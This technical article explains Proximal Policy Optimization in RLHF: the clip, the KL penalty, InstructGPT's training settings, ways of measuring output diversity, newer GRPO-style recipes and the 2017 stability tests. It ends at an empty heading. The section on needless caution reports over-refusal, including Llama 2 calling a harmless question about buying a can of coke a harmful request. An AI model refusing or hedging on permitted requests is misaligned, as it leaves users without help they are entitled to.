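# Proximal Policy Optimization in language-model alignment: conservative updates, training stability and bland responses

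## Training a language model on human preferences, and what "bland" means

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Such algorithms let a system act, score the result and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and later ChatGPT. In both cases the scores came from a model of human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). PPO's distinctive feature is the clip, which removes the incentive to change the model by more than a small amount in each round of training.

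Two claims about PPO recur in the literature: that its clip keeps training stable, and that it produces safe but unexciting models. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes the clip as "forming a trust region to stabilize training", where a trust region is the neighbourhood of the current model within which an update is reliable. *Leftover Lunch* (2023), which proposes a rival method, describes PPO models that became fluent and safe "while generating generic responses regardless of the input". *Escaping Policy Contraction* claims more narrowly that RLHF with PPO often gives less diverse outputs than training on example responses.

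People complained about dull machine conversation before RLHF existed. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) tried to reduce "safe, commonplace responses" such as "I don't know" in systems that had only learned to imitate Twitter exchanges and film subtitles. Blandness can therefore arise without PPO, so anyone who blames PPO for it has to show what PPO adds.

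### Probabilities, sampling and spread

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The same prompt can therefore give different responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, "frog" 0.5 after "The" and "blinked" 0.1 after "The frog", it will begin with "The frog blinked" in about 2 per cent of its attempts. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

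The person running the model can reshape these probabilities without any training. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) describes the usual controls. Temperature flattens or sharpens the whole distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Comparing how varied two models' outputs are means little unless these settings match.

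Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is the average surprise of a sampled token, where surprise is the logarithm of one over the token's probability. If only two tokens are possible, "wise" and "old", a policy that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two tokens. At 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and at 1 and 0 it is zero because the policy always picks the same token.

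Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy has moved from another. It is the average, over tokens drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each token's new probability divided by its old one. If the old policy gave "wise" and "old" 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A policy can diverge from its starting point without any change in entropy. If the probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the policy favors the other word but is just as predictable, so its entropy is the same even though the divergence is about 2.5 bits.

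### One prompt through the three stages

The standard recipe is the one Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. One of their sample instructions, "Write a story about a wise frog", can illustrate it.

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A contractor writes a frog story, and training raises the probability the model gives each token of that story, given the tokens before it. OpenAI had about 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The SFT model writes frog stories roughly as the contractors would.

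The next step is to train the reward model, a separate network that gives each story a single score. The SFT model writes between four and nine frog stories, and a labeller ranks them from best to worst. Four stories give six pairs to learn from, and nine give 36. The reward model learns to score stories so that the difference between two scores equals the log odds of a labeller choosing one story over the other. If one story scores 1.5 and another 0.5, the predicted chance that a labeller chooses the first is 73 per cent. The score combines everything the labeller liked or disliked, from plot to spelling to the absence of anything offensive. Each story is scored on its own, so a frog story gets the same score whether it is the only one the policy ever writes or one of a thousand.

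The last stage, reinforcement learning, involves no humans. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, receives the frog prompt and writes a story, which the reward model scores. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected outcome, and the difference between the actual and expected outcomes is called the advantage. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 prompts from its customers.

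Left to itself, a policy can drift towards text that the reward model overrates. To discourage this, the designers subtract a KL penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π_ref the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The coefficient β controls how much reward the policy loses for drifting from the reference model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) set β to 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. With that value, if each token in a 200-token story is about 5 per cent more likely under the policy than under the reference model, the story has a log ratio of about 10 and loses half a point of reward.

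The clip and the KL penalty both discourage the policy from moving too far, but they measure the distance from different models. The clip compares the policy with the old policy, the version that generated the current batch of responses, which is replaced every round. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which normally stays fixed throughout training. The policy can therefore stay within the clip range in each round and still end up far from where it began.

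Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's updates, because reinforcement learning alone had worsened results on some standard language tests. The responses users saw resulted from all these parts of the training combined.

### Three things that "bland" can mean

The word covers at least three properties, and researchers measure them in different ways.

Low diversity is a property of a set of responses. Per-prompt diversity is how much several responses to the same prompt differ, and across-prompt diversity is how much responses to different prompts differ. To measure them, Kirk and colleagues sample 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. For per-prompt diversity they score each set of 16 and average the 500 scores. For across-prompt diversity they take the first response to each prompt and score those 500 as one set. Mode collapse is the usual term for responses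 concentrating on one or a few kinds when others would serve as well. Using the term requires some idea of how much variety there should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this explicit by counting a model as collapsed only if its outputs are more alike than those of a chosen target, so a model can also be too varied. A question about the boiling point of water needs only one answer, but about 57 per cent of customers' prompts to InstructGPT were for generation or brainstorming, where many different answers can serve.

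A single response can show typical or formulaic content, but only by comparison with other text. Such content is now sometimes called "slop". *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a definition of slop as phrasing that is orders of magnitude more frequent in model output than in human writing. The four types are character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions. Some formulas repeat a pattern of parts of speech rather than particular words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replace each word with its part of speech and look for repeated sequences. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have almost no words in common, but they share a template: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. Longer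 texts have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues also report templates per word.

Needless caution is hedging, evasion or refusal where the prompt gives no cause for it. OpenAI acknowledged the problem early. Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's faults, and when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, it wrote that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it can answer correctly. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for the extreme case, refusal, using 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model cannot do well by complying with everything. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 chat model replied that the question contained "a harmful and illegal request". The test sorts replies into full refusal, partial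 refusal and compliance. Any direct attempt at an answer counts as compliance, however many warnings surround it, so the test measures refusal much better than hedging.

A model can lack diversity, write typical responses or be timid without having the other two faults, so a study that measures one has not measured the others. Three invented models, each given the frog prompt, illustrate this. The first always writes the same story, about a frog who inspects wells for a living and refuses to drink from any of them. It has no diversity, but the story is neither typical nor timid. The second writes about a frog who turns into a prince, a frog who believes its well is the whole world, and a frog who carries a scorpion across a river. These responses are varied, but all of them are typical. The third writes a different and peculiar story each time, but it is timid and breaks off halfway to advise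 against handling wild amphibians.

### How researchers measure diversity

The oldest measure still in wide use is the pair distinct-1 and distinct-2, introduced by Li and colleagues. These are the number of different single words and the number of different word pairs in a set of responses, each divided by the total number of words. "The frog sat" and "the frog slept" contain six words, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.67. Two copies of "the frog sat" would give 0.5. Researchers now usually count longer sequences too and call the family distinct n-grams.

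Such counts don't measure meaning. Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers for sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", which all give the same answer in different words. Another ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" Counting distinct n-grams did not reliably distinguish these two kinds of set. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) found that an n-gram measure rated four rearrangements of one sentence about a couple walking their dog in the park as more diverse than four sentences with different content. Measures of this type also gave high scores to randomly generated nonsense. A long text inevitably reuses words, as *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*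 (2026) points out, so a model that writes at greater length looks less diverse. Kirk and colleagues use a version that corrects for this by dividing by the number of distinct n-grams expected at that length.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much responses differ in meaning. A neural network turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of responses. This score is hard to interpret because answers to the same prompt resemble one another simply by addressing the same subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of responses that answered one prompt with different ideas. Their median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, compared with roughly 0.11 for responses to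 unrelated prompts. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore little evidence of repetition unless we know what different ideas, or different human writers, would score on the same prompt.

*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) measures diversity by checking whether responses contradict each other. A classifier labels every ordered pair of responses as a contradiction, an entailment or neutral. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each entailment subtracts 1, and neutral pairs count 0. This suits replies to a question with opposed answers. It suits frog stories less well, because two entirely different stories need not contradict each other. A model that is merely inconsistent can also get a high score. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found contradictions among one model's answers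 on contested topics and could not decide whether they reflected a plurality of views or incoherence.

Stasaski and Hearst compared several measures on two sets of short dialogue replies. In one set, the sampling temperature controlled the variety. In the other, people followed instructions to write replies with either varied or uniform content. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means that a measure ordered the sets perfectly.

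| Measure | Variety from temperature | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction-based score | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Human raters | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The gaps between the last three rows on content are within the margin of error. Distinct n-grams track temperature closely but content poorly, so a drop in them is weak evidence that a model's replies vary less in content. These results come from replies about a sentence long, and Kirk and colleagues suspect that the same measures work badly on the much longer answers of instruction-following models.

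Newer benchmarks are designed to count ideas more directly. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses NoveltyBench, in which a classifier checks whether each response is functionally equivalent to any earlier one. Absolute diversity scores can rarely be compared across studies. For example, Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, and the lower temperature by itself makes responses more alike.

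### The four candidate causes

Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, without some constraint, reusing a batch of responses for several updates can produce destructively large changes to the policy. If the clip prevents such changes, loosening or removing it should make training runs fail more often, other things being equal.

Blandness is harder, because a PPO-trained model has passed through a whole pipeline and at least four parts of it could be responsible.

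The clip is specific to PPO and closely related algorithms. It limits how much the model changes in each round, which might keep unusual wordings from becoming more likely before common ones replace them.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, so it should preserve that model's variety or dullness.

The objective is to maximise average reward, whichever algorithm is used. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) gives the example of a model that names a product either "Jeepiti", with a reward of 1.0, or "Chats and Giggles", with a reward of 0.4. Proposing each name half the time gives an average reward of 0.7, while proposing "Jeepiti" every time gives 1.0, so nothing in the reward favours keeping "Chats and Giggles".

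The data include the demonstrations, the rankings and the instructions to the people who produced them. If labellers favour familiar phrasing, the reward model learns to score it higher, and a better optimiser will only make the language model use it more. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness and overused phrases to biases in the training data.

Other training methods help to separate these causes because they lack some of PPO's parts. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. It has no clip, so clipping cannot explain a loss of variety under DPO. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clip but replaces the value model with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. Developers often use it for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a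 mathematical answer or runs code. Lambert notes that many of them switch off the KL penalty. If responses become less varied during a run with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, neither that penalty nor human labellers' preferences in the reward can be the cause.

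## How PPO updates a language model, step by step

Researchers were working on the problem behind the clip fifteen years before PPO appeared. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses data collected with one version of a policy to make the next, and its designer has to decide how far the next version may depart from the last. This is difficult because an advantage is based on how texts turn out when the old policy writes the rest. If the old policy writes "The frog blinked" and the rest of the story goes well, "blinked" gets a positive advantage. But the same update may also change what the policy writes after "blinked". The advantage is still roughly right if that change is small, but it may be useless if the change is large.

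### From conservative policy iteration to PPO

Greedy methods estimate the value of every action and then switch entirely to the action with the highest estimate in every situation. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) points out that this can make the policy worse when the values are approximate, though never when they are exact. The loss can be as much as 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the estimates, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, that is 198 times the error. Following the gradient in very small steps avoids this danger but can require an enormous number of samples. In one of the paper's examples, a chain of 50 states, a policy that acts at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal once.

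Their own method, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way towards the greedy policy π′:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token. If the new policy follows the greedy policy a fraction α of the time, the expected gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible damage from outdated advantages grows roughly with α². A small enough α therefore guarantees an improvement, provided the greedy policy has a positive average advantage, A, over the situations that arise under the old policy. If R is the largest possible reward, setting α to (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. However, progress is very slow. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and A = 0.1, the new policy follows the greedy one 0.25% of the time, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

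A mixture of policies is also awkward to run with neural networks, because every round adds another network to keep. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to policies that are not mixtures. They replaced α with a measure of the distance between the old policy and the new one:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4M\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

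Here η is the true expected reward. L is the surrogate, which estimates that reward from the old policy's advantages and the situations that arose under the old policy. The last factor is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation, and M is the largest absolute advantage. An update that raises the right-hand side above its starting value must also raise the true reward.

The constant C is too large for practical use. At γ = 0.99 it is 39,600 times M, so the steps would be tiny. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) therefore drops the penalty and instead maximises L while keeping the average KL divergence from the old policy below a chosen value. The theorem does not strictly cover this version, but in tests on simulated robots and Atari games TRPO tended to improve steadily with little tuning. The theorem is also uninformative without discounting (γ = 1), because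 C is then infinite, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, cite later work that derives a guarantee for language models, whose responses end after a finite number of tokens.

Enforcing TRPO's limit takes a lot of computation, because each update requires a linear approximation of the surrogate, a quadratic approximation of the limit and a special solver for the resulting problem. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) noted in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that TRPO also does not work with networks that include random noise such as dropout, or that share parameters between the policy and the value model. They wanted a method that was as reliable but needed only ordinary gradient steps. A fixed penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy was not enough, because no single coefficient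 suited different problems, or even one problem from start to finish. Clipping the probability ratio takes a few lines of code and scored best among the variants they compared, though the paper gives no theorem guaranteeing that it improves the policy.

### The clipped objective

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the batch comes from a policy that no longer exists, and the probability ratio corrects for this:

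$$r_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the old policy gave "wise" and "old" a probability of 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The ratios r of new to old probability are then 1.8 and 0.2. Each word makes up about half of the old samples, so multiplying by the ratios makes "wise" count for 0.9 and "old" for 0.1, as if the samples came from the new policy. The average of r × A over the old batch, where A is the advantage, therefore estimates how good the new policy's choices are. This average is the surrogate from conservative policy iteration, computed from samples.

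Maximising that average without any restraint would drive the ratio of every well-scored token as high as possible. PPO maximises this instead:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \text{mean}_t\big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. The usual ε is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the possible cases with advantages of +1 and −1.

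| Advantage | Ratio | r × A | Clipped ratio × A | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | pushed up |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | pushed up |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | pushed down |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | pushed down |

A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.3 is already above the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Its objective is 1.2 times the advantage whether the ratio is 1.3 or 1.4, so its gradient is zero. Similarly, a token with a negative advantage stops producing a gradient once its ratio drops below 0.8.

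The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. This can happen because all tokens share the same network weights, so a step that makes one response more likely can make a good token in another response less likely. Suppose such a token has a positive advantage but its ratio has fallen to 0.7. With the clip alone, the objective would be 0.8 times the advantage at every ratio below 0.8, so the gradient would be zero when the policy needs correcting. The minimum selects the unclipped value, 0.7 times the advantage, so the next step raises the token's probability. Likewise, a token with a negative advantage whose ratio has risen to 1.3 keeps its full gradient, which lowers its probability.

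The clipped objective never exceeds the unclipped one because the minimum of two numbers is never larger than either, so Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound. It fully counts changes that worsen the estimate, but ignores improvements past the edge of the band. The bound applies to the surrogate, whereas TRPO's inequality concerned the true reward, so the clipped objective can rise while the true reward falls if the advantages are wrong.

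Clipping also doesn't limit a token's contribution when its advantage is negative and its ratio is high. A token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10 contributes −10, so a single such token can dominate an update. Some training software therefore adds dual clipping, which also removes that token's gradient once the ratio passes a second limit. Lambert gives 3 as the default limit in verl, an open-source training library.

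### One round of training

Ouyang and colleagues published the settings they used for InstructGPT, and these are enough to follow one round in detail.

| Setting | InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters |
| Size of the reward model and of the value model | 6 billion parameters each |
| Responses per round | 512 |
| Gradient steps per round | 8, each on 64 responses |
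| Responses over the whole run | 256,000, to about 31,000 different prompts |
| Clip ε | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |
| Weight on pretraining gradients | 27.8 |

These figures imply about 500 rounds and 4,000 gradient steps, with each prompt coming up about eight times.

The round begins by sampling one response of up to 1,000 tokens from the policy for each of 512 prompts. The program stores the probability of every sampled token, which is the only information from the old policy used to compute the clip.

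The reward model then gives each response one score. OpenAI had shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, so a positive score means the response rated better than a typical demonstration. A reward model can score unfinished text unpredictably when a response hits the length limit, so Lambert recommends scoring only responses that end properly and giving the others a fixed penalty.

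Next, the program subtracts a KL penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. Suppose the three-word story "The frog blinked" has a score of 1. The policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities to the first two words, but the policy gives "blinked" a probability of 0.10 and the reference model gives it 0.05. The penalty for "blinked" is 0.02 × ln(0.10/0.05), or about 0.014, which leaves a reward of 0.986 at that token and zero at the others.

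The value model turns these rewards into advantages. At each position it predicts the total reward still to come, and the program compares successive predictions:

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

R is the reward at the token, V_t is the prediction before it, V_{t+1} is the prediction after it, and δ is the surprise from the token. The advantage adds up the surprises from that token onwards, giving later ones less weight. This method is called generalised advantage estimation, and λ is often set to 0.95. The numbers below continue the example with invented predictions.

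| Token | Reward | Prediction before | Prediction after | Surprise δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.52 |
| frog | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| blinked | 0.986 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The prediction fell after "frog", but the story ended better than predicted, so "frog" still gets a positive advantage. With λ = 0, each token's advantage would be only the prediction error at that token, and training would make "frog" less likely because the value model's prediction fell. With λ = 1, the value model's later predictions would drop out, and "frog" would get the final outcome minus the prediction before it, 0.59. A higher λ gives more weight to outcomes, which are noisy, and less to the value model's predictions, which may be wrong. OpenAI started its value model as a copy of the reward model and kept both at 6 billion parameters even for the largest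 policy, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model had been unstable.

With the advantages fixed, the program shuffles the 512 responses into eight minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. On the first minibatch, the policy has not changed yet, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. The first step changes the shared weights, so the ratios in the second minibatch differ from 1 even though the policy has not trained on those responses. The clip can therefore affect the other seven steps. Alongside these steps, the value model learns to predict the rewards the responses received.

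For its final InstructGPT models, OpenAI added a second gradient to PPO's for every minibatch. This gradient raises the probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and OpenAI multiplied it by 27.8 before adding it. Over the run, training used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning responses. The added gradient reversed most of the decline in scores on standard language tests without much change in labellers' preferences. It also means that InstructGPT's output probabilities partly reflect continued training on human-written text, which most later PPO-trained models lack.

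After the eighth step, the updated policy generates a new batch of responses. The probabilities it assigns to them replace the stored ones, so every ratio starts again from 1.

### Why the clip limits speed and the KL penalty limits distance

With ε = 0.2, the clip removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability has grown by 20% in a round. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. For a token that starts at 0.90, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the clip never stops it from gaining the remaining 10 points. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models, gives a nearly identical example and raises the upper limit to leave rare tokens more room.

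The clip also applies only to tokens the policy sampled. If the probability of "wise" rises from 0.90 to 0.999, the combined probability of all the alternatives falls from 0.10 to 0.001. Their ratios drop to about 0.01 on average, far below the band, but an alternative that appears nowhere in the batch has no term in the objective.

The clipped objective limits the rare token's rise within each round, but it does not include the token's original probability of 0.02. If the probability rises by 20 per cent in every round, it passes 0.10 after nine rounds and reaches 0.53 after eighteen. InstructGPT's training had about 500 rounds. This is the fastest rise the band allows, and a real run is unlikely to match it, because a given prompt came up only about once in 60 rounds and a token at 0.02 appears in about one sample in fifty. However, related prompts move the same weights, so the token can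 also rise in rounds that do not include its own prompt.

The KL penalty does depend on the starting point. Once the token's probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.53, the penalty subtracts β × ln(0.53/0.02) from the reward each time the policy uses the token. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02 that is about 0.07 points, and with a β of 0.2 it would be about 0.66. The penalty grows with the policy's total distance from the reference model, regardless of how many rounds it took to get there. It sets no hard limit, so the policy will still move a long way if the reward model's score rises enough to outweigh the penalty. OpenAI found that a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best.

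The KL penalty changes only the rewards, so a run with a strong penalty and no clip can still take a damaging step, and the penalty for that step appears only in the next round's rewards. Even so, Lambert argues that the KL penalty makes PPO's limit on step size much less important in fine-tuning a language model than in training a game-playing system from scratch. Some developers take only one gradient step per batch. If the same software computes the old and new probabilities, every ratio is then exactly 1 and the clip has no effect.

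### How a ratio can still leave the band

The clip removes a token's own gradient once the ratio has left the band in the direction that increases the objective. It does not pull the ratio back, and the ratio can still move further out because other tokens' gradients change the shared weights and optimisers such as Adam, which OpenAI used, carry momentum over from earlier steps.

*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) cites earlier experiments in which ratios exceeded 4, although the clipping band was meant to end near 1.2. It also proves that a ratio already outside the band can move further out. This can happen when different samples have similar gradients, so that a step for one also changes the ratios of the others. The paper still says that clipping keeps ratios from going too far beyond the band. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that clipping places no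 upper bound on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which TRPO did limit. Both papers concern PPO in general, and the second illustrates its argument with a simulated four-legged robot, so neither shows how often ratios leave the band in language-model training.

The ratio is also a rough measure of how much a language model has changed. Yao and colleagues compare two changes. When a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, although less than a tenth of a percentage point has moved. When a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual band, although 19 percentage points have moved to other tokens. The band is therefore often too strict for very unlikely tokens, which make up most of the vocabulary at any given point, and too loose for likely ones.

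One alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), limits the absolute change in a token's probability. With a limit of 0.2, a token at 0.02 could rise to 0.22 in a round before losing its gradient. DPPO still switches the gradient off abruptly at the limit, so Yao and colleagues propose a version in which the gradient shrinks gradually to zero at the limit. Beyond the limit, the gradient reverses and pushes the token's probability back, which PPO never does.

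### What training recipes use in 2025 and 2026

The developers of the strongest models do not publish many of their training details. *DAPO* states that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 omit details needed to reproduce them. Evidence about current practice therefore comes mainly from training recipes that researchers publish in full.

PPO with a value model is still in use but is no longer the default. Lambert describes its use in Tülu 3, a family of open models from late 2024. Training took four passes over each batch for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. He also cites VAPO (2025), a variant of PPO for long reasoning that keeps the value model. PPO's clipping has remained more widely used than its value model. Yao and colleagues call ratio clipping the dominant recipe in reinforcement learning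 for language models, largely because GRPO also uses it.

In GRPO, if two of eight answers to a math problem are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the group's mean score is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a good step in a wrong answer is penalized. If all eight answers score the same, the group contributes nothing.

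Published recipes differ most in their use of the KL penalty. *DAPO* omits it on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway. *TACLer* (2026) removes it to give the policy more freedom and cites earlier work that found no loss of stability. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for training on advanced science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty only because two H100 graphics processors did not have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model. Two studies from November 2026, *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), keep the penalty. GRPO implementations usually put it directly into the objective, while InstructGPT's training subtracted it from the reward.

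| Recipe | Source of advantages | Band for the ratio | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | value model | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.02 |
| *DAPO* (2025) | group | 0.8 to 1.28 | none |
| *TACLer* (2026) | group | upper limit raised | none |
| *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) | group | wider for rare tokens | 0 |
| *Aryabhata 2* (2026) | group | upper limit raised | none |
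| *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) | group | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.01 |
| *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) | group | equal margins above and below 1 | 0.04 |

Most of these recipes have changed the clip, usually by raising the upper limit and leaving the lower one at 0.8. *Flexible Entropy Control* makes both limits depend on the token's probability, so the upper limit is about 1.5 for a token with probability 0.02 and about 1.28 for one with probability 0.90.

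With PPO's clip, a rare but important token, such as the start of a key reasoning step, can leave the band early in a round and contribute nothing to the remaining steps. Two newer methods address this weakness by changing what the clip acts on. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. Changes in individual tokens largely average out over a long response, so the band is narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the settings Lambert lists. Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) limits the weight that the ratio gives a token but never removes the token's gradient.

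## Experiments on whether clipping keeps training stable

A training run is unstable if its reward collapses, if the KL divergence from the old policy or the reference model rises sharply, or if the model's text degenerates into repetition or gibberish. These signs can appear separately. For example, the reward can keep rising while the text gets worse. A direct test of clipping would remove it, keep everything else the same, and check for all three signs.

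### The 2017 test on simulated robots

In the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, Schulman and colleagues tested whether clipping keeps training stable. They trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, with three random starts per task and a million time steps per run. They rescaled the scores so that a policy acting at random got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged all 21 runs.

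| Restraint on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clip, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best of three settings | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best of four settings | 0.72 |

The KL penalty in these runs penalized distance from the old policy, so, like the clip, it discouraged large changes in each round. The adaptive version doubled the penalty's coefficient after a round that moved the policy too far and halved the coefficient after a round that moved the policy too little.

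Training without any restraint can clearly go badly wrong, but the average score of −0.39 doesn't show how often it does. The score is negative because of a single task, in which a simulated "half cheetah" has to run. If the other six tasks had averaged 0.5, the half cheetah would have needed an average of about −5.7 to produce that figure. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is also weak. The best clip setting beat the best penalty setting by 0.08, while the three clip settings differed by up to 0.12, and the paper gives no margins of error.

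These policies were also very different from language models. Each was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units that started from random weights and sampled its movements from a normal distribution. A language model starts RLHF already able to write competently, chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and usually gets one score at the end of a response. An update that ruins a half-trained robot policy may have little effect on a model with billions of parameters and established behavior, or it may do more damage because the model has more abilities to lose.

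PPO's reputation also rested on its higher scores than TRPO. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of that gain to code details, such as reward rescaling, that papers describe as secondary or leave out. Comparing two complete algorithms is therefore poor evidence about the effect of clipping. The finding does not show that a policy can do without limits on its updates, because TRPO limits them too.

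### Pattern collapse in a chat model

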